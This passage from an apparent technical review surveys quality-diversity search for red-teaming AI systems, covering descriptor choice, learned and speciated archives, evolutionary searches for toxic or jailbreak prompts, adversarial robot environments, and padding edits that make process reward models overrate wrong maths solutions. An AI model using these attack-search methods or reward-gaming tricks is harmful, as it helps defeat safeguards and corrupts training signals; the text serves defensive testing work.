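In the small maze, searches driven by direction scored higher than those driven by final position, as expected, because the score is based on direction. In the first of the larger mazes, the two groups scored about the same. In the hardest maze, the searches driven by final position scored significantly higher, even though they did not use direction.

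When driven by direction, only one of the five algorithms ever reached the exit of the hardest maze, and it found two solutions in 20 runs. In both larger mazes, the searches driven by direction made less progress than the version that selected only for closeness, while every version that used final position made more.

In these results, the choice of descriptor largely determined whether the search found any solution in the hardest maze, so the choice can severely limit a search. But a search can also find many kinds of solution that its own descriptors don't capture, sometimes more than a search designed to look for them.

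A version of novelty search with local competition that combined both descriptors was among the best by QD-score on all three mazes. However, searches driven by final position alone tended to be better at reaching the exits than the combined ones. Pugh and colleagues didn't correct their significance tests for the large number of comparisons, and they present the results as pointing to possible differences, not as a ranking.

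Type of harm and style of attack are probably closer to direction than to final position, since a search can try every combination of the two without the target ever giving a harmful answer. For an agent with tools, an aligned descriptor might be how far the agent got in a harmful task before it stopped. That descriptor gives little information about the kind of failure, which is a reason to put it in a second archive.

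Alignment matters less when the target is easy to break. Pugh and colleagues suggest first running a search for quality alone. If that search consistently succeeds, an unaligned descriptor will probably be good enough. To check whether a second descriptor is aligned, they suggest running novelty search on it. If the descriptor is aligned, novelty search should at least beat the search for quality.

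### Studies that change only the descriptors

No published study seems to have changed only the axes of a fixed grid in a search with a language-model mutator and compared the failures found. The best evidence comes from other fields.

Medina and Benton (2026), in *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes*, searched DNA for motifs, the short patterns to which particular proteins bind. Related proteins often have nearly identical motifs, so a search can easily settle on the wrong one. Medina and Benton ran MAP-Elites with three pairs of descriptors. Each pair combined the motif's length with its share of the DNA letters G and C, its symmetry, or how much variation it allows at each position. They also ran an evolutionary algorithm that simply kept the 625 best candidates.

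A run succeeded if at least one stored motif matched the intended protein better than any other protein in a reference database. The table shows the number of successes in 30 runs for the two proteins on which the descriptor pairs differed most.

| Protein | Length and G/C share | Length and symmetry | Length and variation | No descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YY1 | 29 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| JUND | 23 | 18 | 13 | 0 |

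For YY1, the difference between 29 and 16 successes is very unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.0002). For the other three proteins, every pair succeeded in at least 29 runs, while the search without descriptors succeeded in 30, 16 and 0. So every pair did better than no descriptors on four of the five proteins, but a poorly chosen pair could still miss the target in about half the runs.

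This was hard to see from coverage, as the archives filled 83.5% to 88% of their 625 cells. *Motif Diversity in Human Liver ChIP-seq Data Using MAP-Elites* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, also found that archives built with different descriptors had similar coverage but clearly different contents. In the newer study, the more than 500 elites in an archive represented only about 2 to 10 distinct motifs on average, depending on the protein and the descriptors. Symmetry gave the fewest, at 2 to 4, and variation the most, at 7 to 10. Yet variation had the fewest successes on JUND, so an archive with more distinct motifs wasn't necessarily more likely to contain the right one.

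*Robots that can adapt like animals*, by contrast, found that the choice of descriptor had a limited effect on the robot's speed after damage. It used an archive of walking styles to help a damaged robot find one that still worked. In simulation, the researchers tried ten alternatives to the usual descriptor, the share of time each leg touches the ground. These included the energy used by each leg and the tilt of the body. The median speed after damage stayed within 17% of the original result for all ten.

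The two results are compatible. The robot needed only one good way to walk, and many would have worked, while Medina and Benton were looking for one particular motif. A tester who only wants to know whether a system can fail badly may therefore not need to worry much about the axes, though they matter more to one who wants to find every important kind of failure.

*DeepHyperion* (2021) searched for failures in systems that recognise handwritten digits or drive a simulated car, and repeated the search with different pairs of features. In the digit test, it found more than 100 failures with every pair. But it measured the variety of each pair's failures on the map defined by that pair, so the results don't show whether different pairs revealed different failures.

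The closest experiment with a language-model mutator has no fixed grid. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sorted adversarial prompts into groups by similarity and chose parents from these groups. They compared two measures of similarity, one based on numerical representations of the prompts' meaning and the other on a model's estimate of whether each prompt logically implies the other. Each version had ten runs of 2,000 prompts from the same 50 starting prompts.

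With the same clustering method, both measures led to a median quality of 0.80 for the best 50 prompts, but the first produced a median of 55 groups and the second only 2. Among the prompts that scored above 0.9, the first measure produced 21 groups covering 20 of the starting topics. The second produced 70 ungrouped prompts covering only seven topics, and 34 of those prompts came from a single topic.

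So the descriptor can change which attacks a search finds without changing how strong they are. But these figures exaggerate the difference in repetition, because each group of similar prompts counts once, whatever its size, while ungrouped prompts count individually. One setting of the clustering method also differed between the two versions. The topics describe only the prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the target failed in different ways.

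A direct test would run the same mutator, target and judge several times on each of two grids, equal in size but with different descriptors. People would then group the failures without knowing which grid produced them. Runs with the same descriptors will find somewhat different failures by chance, so the choice of descriptors matters only to the extent that failures differ more between grids than between runs on the same grid.

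## Learned descriptors and archives without a fixed grid

A tester who can't list the right axes in advance can have the search measure how similar scenarios are instead. Methods differ in what they compare, such as sensor readings, people's judgements, the target's internal activations or the wording of prompts. The search can't distinguish scenarios that differ only in something the comparison leaves out.

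### Descriptors learned from behaviour

Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, tested AURORA, an algorithm that learns its descriptor from a robot's raw sensor data. AURORA uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the input from them, and takes those numbers as the descriptor.

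AURORA alternates between two phases (*Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, 2022). In the first, it searches in the usual way and files each new behaviour by its current descriptor. In the second, it retrains the autoencoder on the whole archive and recomputes every stored descriptor. Retraining is frequent at first (after 10, 30, 60 and 100 iterations), when most behaviours are new, and becomes rarer later.

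A fixed grid wouldn't suit this, because nobody knows the range of the learned numbers in advance and every retraining changes it. AURORA instead stores a behaviour if its distance from the nearest stored one exceeds a threshold d. To keep the number of stored behaviours n close to a target N, it keeps adjusting the threshold:

d ← d · (1 + K · (n − N))

K is a small positive constant. If the archive grows too large, d rises, and new behaviours have to differ more to get in.

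In three simulated tasks with 20 runs each, AURORA covered almost as much of the hand-written descriptor's range as a search that used that descriptor directly, and it found variety that the descriptor ignored. In one task, a robot arm pushes a puck, and the hand-written descriptor was the puck's final position. AURORA received the puck's whole path and found more varied routes to the same spot, although its solutions had lower average quality when sorted by final position. In another, a six-legged robot walks to different places. AURORA found more combinations of body tilt, and in some runs the robot rolled onto its back. This advantage appeared only when the autoencoder could keep more than two numbers.

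In a separate test, *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that AURORA, which uses learned descriptors, performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites.

For the marketplace of forty purchasing agents, the sensor data could be a log of 800 entries recording whether each agent's order failed at each of 20 steps. The sudden panic and the slow failure would differ in hundreds of entries, so AURORA could probably distinguish them without anyone adding an axis for time. But suppose the log also has one entry for whether any agent forged an approval. An autoencoder is trained to minimise its total reconstruction error, so it can leave out that one entry of 801 with almost no increase in that error, even if the entry is the most important fact in the log.

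A learned code can also separate similar behaviors. When limited to two numbers per code, AURORA gave very different codes to some robots that ended up close together in a maze. Grillotti and Cully got a more orderly map by training a new autoencoder from scratch on the same archive, so AURORA's gradual retraining probably caused the problem.

### Asking people what is similar

*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticises descriptors like AURORA's because they capture whatever varies most among the current solutions, which may not be what matters for finding better ones. Its own method learns from similarity judgements, in which a person sees three solutions and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first.

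The method turns each solution into a list of features and learns a projection that reduces the list to a few numbers z. If the person says that solution 1 is more like solution 2 than solution 3, training reduces the loss

max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is distance and m is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once solution 3 is farther from solution 1 than solution 2 is, by at least m. As the search finds better solutions, the method collects new judgements on them and updates the projection.

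In one test, a robot arm had to reach as many positions as possible. The table gives QD-scores on a scale of 0 to 100, measured on the true axes, the coordinates of the arm's tip. The middle column covers everything the search found, and the last covers only what remained in the archive. For AURORA, each column shows the best of four versions.

| Descriptor | Everything found | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
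| AURORA | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Similarity judgements, learned once | 54.5 | 31.8 |
| Similarity judgements, updated during the search | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| True axes | 74.8 | 74.8 |

The difference between the columns is the variety that the search found and then discarded. With AURORA's descriptors, the search discarded most of the variety it found. Judgements greatly reduced this loss here but not in a maze task, where the final archive scored 22.5 with updated judgements, 22.9 with the best version of AURORA and 42.7 with the true axes.

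In these two tests, Ding and colleagues computed each judgement from the true positions instead of asking people, so the method received perfect answers about the same axes they used for scoring. The tests show that the method can recover known axes from comparisons, but not that people's comparisons would reveal useful new ones.

A test with an image generator is closer to real use because image generation has no true axes. The judgements came from a model trained on human data. In a blind survey, people found the method's images more diverse than the generator's best ordinary output 67% of the time, and less diverse 25% of the time. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), which developed a similar method in parallel, also reports that its descriptors fit human requirements more closely than those learned from data alone.

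For a search over failures, people would have to compare what the target did. Someone who looked at when the orders failed would probably call the panic and the slow failure different, but someone who saw only the two false messages might not. The descriptor can therefore capture only the differences people notice. Ding and colleagues worked with robots and images, where differences are easier to see than a forged approval in a long log.

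### Letting a language model propose the axes

Bradley and colleagues suggested that a language model could propose the descriptors. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, tried this with a simulated robot arm. They gave GPT-4o a task in plain English and a list of quantities that the simulator reports. The model proposed four moments, such as the first contact between gripper and mug, and four quantities, such as the mug's position. Each combination of a moment and a quantity is a descriptor with its own grid, for a total of 16 grids. The search runs each new motion once and enters it in all of them, so a motion that is outperformed in one grid can still be kept in another.

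The language model also wrote the test for success and three quality functions. The search kept the function that led to the most successes in a short trial.

The table shows how many different successful motions each method found, counted on the grid of a hand-written descriptor and averaged over five runs.

| Task | Hand-written descriptor | One proposed descriptor | 16 proposed descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|
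| Grasp a mug | 6 | 141 | 376 |
| Open a drawer | 113 | 97 | 334 |
| Turn on a tap | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Push a mug | 110 | 138 | 141 |

The 16 proposed descriptors did at least as well as the hand-written one on every task, even though results were counted on the hand-written descriptor's grid. Garrabé and colleagues explain that hand-written descriptors tend to describe successful motions well but do little to help the search find them. In this respect, they resemble the unaligned descriptors in Pugh and colleagues' mazes. Garrabé and colleagues expect the hand-written descriptor to overtake the proposed ones on its own grid in longer runs.

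The experiments did not test several hand-written descriptors together, so part of the gain may come from having 16 grids, regardless of how the descriptors were designed. The results for grasping also varied widely between runs.

Proposed descriptors remain readable because each is a short function with a plain meaning, such as the mug's position at first contact. But the language model can choose only from the quantities on its list, so it can't propose price as an axis if the marketplace log doesn't record prices. It is also likely to suggest what most people would think of, and asking again may not help much. Garrabé and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0, which makes its answers nearly the same every time.

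### Q-DEG: sorting environments by the target's activations

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the descriptor from inside the target model. Its method, Q-DEG, tests vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on camera images and a written instruction. A scenario is an environment described by 25 numbers, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. The instruction stays the same, and a program repairs scenes that no longer fit it, for example by moving a bowl back next to a plate.

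The target attempts the task four times in each environment. At the start of each attempt, Q-DEG records the activations in the target's last layer before its action output, which number between 1,024 and 4,096 depending on the model. It averages the activations over the four attempts and reduces them to two numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Zhao and colleagues fitted these directions in advance on 32 random environments per task. The two numbers determine the environment's cell in a 100 × 100 archive.

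Quality is the share of attempts that fail, except that an environment in which all four fail gets a quality of zero. Zhao and colleagues wanted environments that the robot can sometimes handle, because they later retrained each target on its own successes. The rule avoids impossible scenes, much as MADRID's regret avoids positions in which any football team would concede. It also penalises serious failures. If the target fails with probability p, the expected quality is

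p − p⁴

because p⁴ is the chance that all four attempts fail. This peaks at p ≈ 0.63. An environment that defeats the robot 90% of the time scores 0.24 on average, about the same as one that defeats it 25% of the time. A tester looking for the worst failures would need another way to rule out impossible scenes.

Q-DEG's mutation operator is numerical and uses no language model. CMA-ES, the optimiser that Fontaine and Nikolaidis used as a baseline, draws eight environments at a time from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards those with high scores. When none of the eight improves on the archive, it restarts around the best environment in a randomly chosen filled cell.

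The score it receives depends on a threshold t for each cell, which starts at zero. An environment with quality f gets the score f − t, minus a penalty for any repair, and the threshold then rises:

t ← 0.9 · t + 0.1 · max(f, t)

Suppose three environments with quality 0.75 land in the same new cell and none needs repair. The score falls by a tenth with each return to the cell, from 0.75 to 0.675 to about 0.61. If the score were only the improvement over the current elite, the second and third would score zero. With four attempts there are only four possible qualities, so such ties would be common and would give the optimiser little to learn from.

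Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random sampling near the normal environment and with CMA-ES rewarded only for failures. Each method had 3,200 attempts, enough for 800 environments, so Q-DEG could fill at most 8% of a 10,000-cell archive. They counted the environments in which the target failed at least once and succeeded at least once. On two of the three targets, plain CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG, but its environments clustered around a few arrangements. On the most robust target, π0.5, Q-DEG found more. Q-DEG's environments also looked more varied for all three targets, as measured by an image model that the search didn't use.

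Sampling evenly from the whole range of environments produced only 0, 29 and 179 such environments on the three targets. Most of the scenes were so unusual that the robot failed every time.

The targets retrained on Q-DEG's environments were also more robust. The table shows success rates averaged over the normal tasks and three sets of difficult environments, one from each search method.

| Target | Before retraining | Random sampling | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
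|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52% | 49% | 46% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 70% | 65% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 67% | 69% | 79% | 81% |

Retraining with Q-DEG lowered success on the normal tasks by 2 to 7 percentage points. The averages also include Q-DEG's own environments, where it has an advantage. Without them, the retrained π0.5 succeeds 81% of the time with Q-DEG and 82% with CMA-ES. Q-DEG still leads on the other two targets.

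This is good evidence for rewarding variety, but Zhao and colleagues had no baseline with hand-chosen axes, so it doesn't show that the target's activations are a better descriptor than, for example, camera angle and scene brightness. The method also requires access to those activations, so it can't be used on models available only through an interface.

Q-DEG can also miss differences between failures. The two directions capture only about half of the variation in the activations, and what separates two failures may lie in the other half. The activations come from the first moment, before the robot has moved, so an environment where the robot drops the bowl can share a cell with one where it picks up the wrong bowl if the two scenes produced similar activations.

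### Speciation

Evolutionary algorithms can also work without axes. In speciation, the search groups similar candidates into "species" as it runs and chooses parents by species. New species can appear at any time.

*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) adds speciation to ToxSearch, an evolutionary search for prompts that lead a model to produce toxic text. The best prompt in each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve and may later become part of a new species. A species keeps at most 25 prompts, and it stops supplying parents after seven generations without progress.

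In five runs, the highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, though another passage contradicts this by giving a maximum of 1.0. The prompts also covered more topics with species. But both versions were equally good at finding moderately toxic responses, and the runs were short.

A larger comparison did not reproduce the advantage in peak toxicity. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, ran both versions and RainbowPlus seven times each, with 1,000 prompts per run. Peak toxicity did not differ significantly among the three methods. The version with species had the lowest median and took longer to find toxic responses.

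The diversity results depended on the measure. In every run, the 50 most toxic prompts from RainbowPlus, which uses a fixed grid, were farther apart on average than those from the other two methods. Speciation produced more clusters, but a cluster needed at least three similar prompts, so 50 dissimilar prompts would have counted as no clusters. Average distance is therefore the better measure of variety here.

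Their November 2026 study compared two similarity measures and showed that the choice of measure can change which topics a search covers. It also compared two ways of forming species. One uses leaders, as before. The other uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that links nearby prompts and puts all connected prompts into one species. Two dissimilar prompts can therefore share a species if a chain of similar prompts connects them. In the marketplace, a chain could run from a false message about stock to one about deliveries, then to one about a delivery system that is down, and finally to a real outage.

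Shelar and Desell applied each combination to 3,139 existing prompts and counted the prompts whose topic differed from the rest of their species. They then ran ten searches with each combination and ten without species. "Meaning" and "implication" in the table are the two similarity measures.

| Similarity and grouping | Off-topic members | Species, median | Quality of the best 50, median |
|---|---|---|---|
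| Meaning, leaders | 0.14% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Meaning, chains | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leaders | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, chains | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

Implication did so badly with chains because it linked some prompts on different topics, and a few such links are enough to join large groups. The number of links wasn't the cause, because when Shelar and Desell adjusted the thresholds so that both measures linked about the same share of pairs, the largest species still held 96% of the grouped prompts when linked by implication and 14% when linked by meaning.

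Forming species by chains led to higher median quality than forming them by leaders, but the 95% intervals for the difference include zero with both measures. The best 50 prompts became less varied during the search in every version, as measured with a different language model, and sorting prompts into many species didn't consistently slow this loss with either method.

### Failures that the embedding represents as alike

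An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a text, an image or a situation. If a descriptor depends only on the embedding, it can't separate two failures with the same embedding, however it was learned. For a linear projection A and two embeddings e and e′, the distance between the descriptors satisfies

‖Ae − Ae′‖ ≤ s · ‖e − e′‖

where s is the most that A can stretch any distance. Training on human judgements can increase s and so enlarge a small difference that people consider important. If the difference is zero, nothing can enlarge it. The projection in Q-DEG has s = 1, so it can only preserve distances or shrink them.

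This matters for prompts because a small change in wording can have a large effect. Changing a delivery time from nine days to six barely alters the text of a message, but only one version may cause the slow failure.

The natural remedy is to include the target's behavior in the distance measure. The first two speciation studies do this, giving a 70% weight to the distance between prompts and 30% to the distance between responses, which is based on eight scores such as toxicity. In practice, the responses barely affect the total. Among the 100 starting prompts in the June 2026 study, the median distance was 0.434 between prompts and 0.022 between responses. After weighting, responses contribute about 0.007 to a typical total of 0.311, or 2%.

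The response scores may count for more later, when some responses are very toxic, but probably still not enough to separate two prompts with the same embedding. That would require a distance of at least 0.25 / 0.3 ≈ 0.83 between their responses, measured as the square root of the average squared difference in the eight scores. Even if five scores changed from 0 to 1, the distance would be only √(5/8) ≈ 0.79, so a prompt would still join the leader.

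Giving the responses more weight isn't enough. At a weight of 50%, the distances between responses were so small that four in five pairs of starting prompts fell below the threshold for being grouped together. Shelar and Desell would also have had to rescale these distances or lower the threshold. Even then, eight scores for toxic language couldn't distinguish a panic from a slow failure.

An embedding may place a request close to its opposite. A model that predicts whether one prompt implies another could in principle separate the two, but in the November study such a model also grouped prompts on unrelated topics.

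A direct test would take pairs of scenarios with nearly the same embedding, have people identify the pairs where the target's behaviour shows different failures, and count how many of those pairs the descriptor separates. None of these studies did this. Ding and colleagues came closest by checking how well their descriptor predicted judgements it had not been trained on. In the robot-arm task, more accurate predictions were associated with higher QD-scores.

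### Fixing failures that have no name

A cell in Q-DEG's archive is identified only by two coordinates, each a weighted sum of thousands of activations, so a developer has less idea where to start than with a cell labelled "service outage, six or more agents". Garrabé and colleagues likewise consider learned descriptors in general harder to explain, because the learning doesn't take the task into account.

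Learned axes also make it hard to track progress. AURORA's descriptors change each time it retrains its encoder and differ between runs, so a developer can't check whether a cell that was full of failures last month still is. Q-DEG keeps its axes fixed during a search, but retraining the target changes the target's activations, so the same environment may fall into another cell. The developer can still rerun the stored environments one by one.

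People can name the groups afterwards, but this takes work. To assign topics to the 3,139 prompts in their November study, Shelar and Desell manually reviewed 1,492 conflicts, mixed cases and new topics. Naming what the target did wrong would take longer.

The loss matters more for some repairs than for others. Zhao and colleagues retrained their robots directly on successful attempts, so they didn't have to name the failures first. Their environments were also readable, since each was a list of positions, angles and colours. But a developer who has to write a new rule for purchasing agents, or explain to a customer what went wrong, needs to know what the failures have in common.

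A tester could keep both a readable grid and a learned archive without extra runs of the target. Scenarios that survive only in the learned archive would be worth reading first, because the readable grid had no separate cell for them.

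## What a filled archive shows about safety

After searching for failures, a developer has to decide whether the system is safe enough to release. Even an archive with 90% coverage may miss severe failures, because a search can fill a cell without finding the worst failures that belong in it.

### Three kinds of coverage

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, by Ibne Farabi Shihab and Fariya Afrin, separates three figures that are easy to confuse:

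- Visitation coverage is the share of cells in which the search has tried at least one valid scenario.
- Exploit coverage is the share of cells in which the search has found a failure.
- Robustness coverage is the share of cells for which the tester can prove, after a repair, an upper limit on how badly any scenario could make the target fail.

Papers that report "coverage" usually mean visitation coverage, which can be high even when exploit coverage is zero. In *Manifold of Failure*, for example, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the grid for GPT-5-Mini without finding a failing cell. Those cells could still contain failures, because a cell can hold far more scenarios than a search tries. If the worst failure found in a cell has quality 0.3, the worst possible one is at least 0.3 and might be 1.

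For the same reason, training the target to resist a cell's elite doesn't make the cell safe, because other scenarios in the cell may still work. A proven limit usually has to come from outside the search. For example, purchasing agents that share an account with a $1,000 limit can't lose more than $1,000, whatever messages they receive.

### What the share of repaired cells can prove

Let the severity of a cell be the quality of the worst scenario it could contain, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the archive has M cells, and for a share ρ of them the tester has proved that the severity after the repair is at most ε. Let U be the highest severity among the other cells before the repair. Retraining a model can make it worse elsewhere, so let ζ be the largest increase in severity that the repair causes in any of the other cells.

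The severities of the repaired cells then add up to at most ρMε, and those of the other cells to at most (1 − ρ)M(U + ζ). Dividing the total by M gives

average severity ≤ ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · (U + ζ)

If a repair lowers 90% of the cells to 0.05 and the rest are as bad as 1, the average is at most 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.145. (The scale ends at 1, so ζ adds nothing.) The tester also knows that at most 10% of the cells are worse than 0.05, but the worst case is still 1, as it was before the repair.

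Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing a larger share of cells does not always reduce the worst case. If every cell has the same severity and the repair lowers it to zero in some of them, the worst case stays the same until every cell is repaired.

They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells of known severity, with a few peaks among many mild cells. MAP-Elites explored the grid in small steps. At several points in the search, an idealised repair reduced the severity of every visited cell to 0.0167 and left the others unchanged. The table's last column gives the worst-case severity expected if it fell in proportion to coverage.

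| Trials | Coverage | Worst remaining severity | Proportional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

After 96% of the cells were repaired, the worst remaining failure was still 0.616, about eleven times what it would have been if it had fallen in proportion to the repairs. Between 500 and 1,000 trials, coverage rose by 27 percentage points, but the worst case did not change.

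The simulation only confirms the arithmetic, since no real repair works this cleanly. The simulated search was also easier than a real one because each cell had a single severity, which one visit revealed.

### A guarantee based on distance

A limit on the worst case needs information about how far the untested scenarios are from the tested ones. Suppose the tester has a finite set of tested scenarios, each with quality at most ε after the repair. Let r be the greatest distance from any possible scenario to its nearest tested one, and let L be the most that quality can change per unit of distance. Any scenario is then within r of a tested one, and its quality can be at most L · r higher, so

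worst case ≤ ε + L · r

With ε = 0.05, r = 0.1 and L = 2, no failure can be worse than 0.25. With L = 10, the formula gives a limit of 1.05, which is above the top of the scale and so doesn't rule out any failure.

Nobody knows how to measure L or r for the space of all prompts, so for now this guarantee is more useful as an explanation of what is missing than as a tool. The distance has to compare complete scenarios, because a distance between cells ignores variation within a cell. It also has to reflect how the target behaves. If the distance were based on wording, L would be enormous, because a tiny change to a message can cause the slow failure in the marketplace.

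Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on an archive of 25 cells from a real model, assuming a repair that left ε = 0.02. They measured distance on the grid and used 0.46 for L, the largest ratio they had observed (the true L could be higher). With the 20 worst cells tested, the result was 0.02 + 0.46 · 1 = 0.48, which is higher than the worst failure they had found before any repair (0.294). With all 25 cells tested, r was zero and the result was 0.02, but only because their distance measure ignored differences within cells. They don't treat either number as a guarantee.

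### Results on real reward models

That archive came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, in this case to a maths problem. Developers use such models to choose among candidate solutions and to train other models to reason. If a wrong solution can outscore a correct one, the training may reward mistakes.

A scenario in this search is an edit to a correct solution. The target fails if the edit makes the final answer wrong but raises the solution's overall score. Quality is how much the score rises. The grid sorts edits by five types and five sizes.

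Shihab and Afrin tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 107 correct solutions to school-level problems, with 45 edits per solution. They found 44 failures across 10 of the 25 cells and 18 of the 107 problems when the overall score was the average of the step scores. They found only one failure when they used the lowest step score instead.

Nearly all the failures came from padding, meaning extra steps that scored well individually. If a solution has k steps with average score r̄, adding m steps with average score ū changes the overall average by

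m / (k + m) · (ū − r̄)

Adding four steps that average 0.95 to six that average 0.70, for example, raises the score by 0.10. Extra steps can't raise the lowest score, which explains the difference between the two scoring rules. In a control experiment, neutral filler also worked, so the padding didn't need to be deceptive.

A second reward model, from the RLHFlow project, shows why exploit coverage is a poor measure of danger. The search found failures in all 25 cells for this model and in 10 for Qwen, so the RLHFlow model looks much worse by exploit coverage. But its worst known failure is more than 50 times smaller, with an increase of 0.005 compared with 0.294 for Qwen.

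A third model appeared to have no failures because the software couldn't read its scores and returned zero for every solution. Shihab and Afrin noticed and threw the run out, but an empty archive from a broken test looks the same as one from a safe system. A tester can guard against this by first running the search on a system known to fail.

The grid was so small that MAP-Elites had no advantage in finding failures. With the same 45 trials per solution, random edits and a plain run through the grid each found failures in 12 cells, compared with 10 for MAP-Elites and three for a search for the single worst edit.

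### What the repair owed to the archive

To test a repair, Shihab and Afrin searched for failures on 53 of the problems, fine-tuned the Qwen model on them, and ran new searches on the other 54 problems. They then repeated this with training examples from other sources. Each figure in the last column is an average over the 54 problems, counting problems where the search found no failure as zero.

| Source of training examples | Runs | Problems with a failure | Average largest increase |
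|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 8 | 0.021 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Random edits | 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| All cells in turn | 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Strongest edits only | 2 | 2 and 2 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary solutions only | 2 | 8 and 8 | 0.021 |

Fine-tuning on failures clearly helped, while fine-tuning on ordinary solutions had no effect. But failures from the archive helped no more than failures from random edits, even though the archive supplied 20 training examples and the other sources only 13. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the gains came from adversarial fine-tuning, not from the archive's variety.

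This conclusion is fair for the experiment, but the experiment is a weak test of whether variety helps in general. All 20 failures in the archive's training set were of one type, padding, so the model had hardly any variety to benefit from. A target with several unrelated weaknesses might give a different result.

The repair was also incomplete. Before the repair, the largest increase was 0.333, and the new searches still found increases of 0.177 to 0.212. The repaired models ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably than before, but they gave inflated scores to both.

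On a harder set of problems, the search found 41 failures before the repair, and a new search found none after it. Even so, robustness coverage is zero by Shihab and Afrin's definition, because finding no failures doesn't prove an upper limit for any cell.

### Lucky elites

A scenario's quality is often estimated by averaging a few trials, not known exactly as assumed so far. MAP-Elites keeps the scenario with the highest average in each cell, so it tends to keep scenarios whose averages were high by chance.

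Suppose the search runs each scenario four times and records the share of trials in which the target fails. A scenario that makes the target fail 20% of the time will do so in all four trials with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. Among 2,000 such scenarios, about three will have a recorded failure rate of 100%, and the chance of at least one is 96%.

The error is also permanent, because nothing beats a perfect score. A later scenario in the same cell that makes the target fail nine times out of ten can at best tie, so the search discards it. On a scale without a maximum, the elite can still be replaced, but mostly by something even luckier, so the stored scores drift further from the true values. Flageat and Cully write that in noisy domains the final collection can consist mostly of lucky solutions.

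The simplest remedy is to test every scenario more times, but that leaves fewer trials for new ones. With 1,024 trials per round and 32 per scenario, a search can try only 32 new scenarios each round. Flageat and colleagues found that repeated testing worked well on some simple robot tasks but limited the search on harder ones.

It seems better to concentrate the extra trials on the elites, since selection favors scenarios with lucky results. Flageat and colleagues added their re-testing to an existing algorithm and tried it on three simulated walking robots. Re-testing took a quarter of each round's trials, and they kept the total number of trials the same. After they corrected the archives with many repeated trials, the QD-score was higher with re-testing for all three robots.

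A tester who can't change the search can still re-test its results. Re-running 100 elites ten times each takes 1,000 trials, compared with 8,000 for the search in the example. A scenario with a true failure rate of 20% has less than a one in 10,000 chance of producing eight or more failures in ten new trials. The tester has to leave out the original four trials, because the search selected the scenario for its high score in them.

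Comparing responses directly, as Rainbow Teaming does, doesn't remove the problem. Samvelyan and colleagues store each elite's response with its prompt, and a new prompt must produce a more harmful response to replace it. A prompt that once got an unusually harmful response can therefore hold its cell for a long time, even if it rarely gets one again. Generating a new response to the elite prompt for every comparison would help, but it would require one more call to the target each time.

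Luck also affects success counts. Samvelyan and colleagues allow each prompt four attempts, so a prompt that works 20% of the time counts as a success with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) both warn that extra attempts alone raise the success rate. Allowing several attempts can still be right, since a real attacker can also try again, but a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

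### When the judge is wrong

Re-testing filters out prompts that succeeded by luck, but it doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. This happened when Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to look for prompts that make a model assist with cyberattacks. Each archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten attack tactics and ten prompt lengths. The automatic judge rated every prompt in every archive as successful, for all four targets. Human experts checked one archive per target and agreed on 94% of the prompts for Llama 2-chat 7B, 92% for CodeLlama 7B, and 80% for both Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B.

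The 100% was not strong evidence, because the search had used the same kind of judge to decide which prompts to keep. The two models that made up the judge, Llama 2-chat 70B and CodeLlama 34B, were also the two targets with the most false successes. Perhaps they were poor at judging their own answers, but they were also the largest targets, and one archive per model is too little data to separate the two explanations.

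A search can turn a small error rate into a full archive. Suppose the target is perfectly safe and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. A Rainbow Teaming run with 32,000 candidates tries about 320 per cell, so the chance that a given cell ends up with at least one false failure is 1 − 0.99³²⁰, or 96%. The archive would look almost the same as that of a very unsafe model. (Errors that depend on the topic would be less evenly spread, but easier for the search to find and exploit.)

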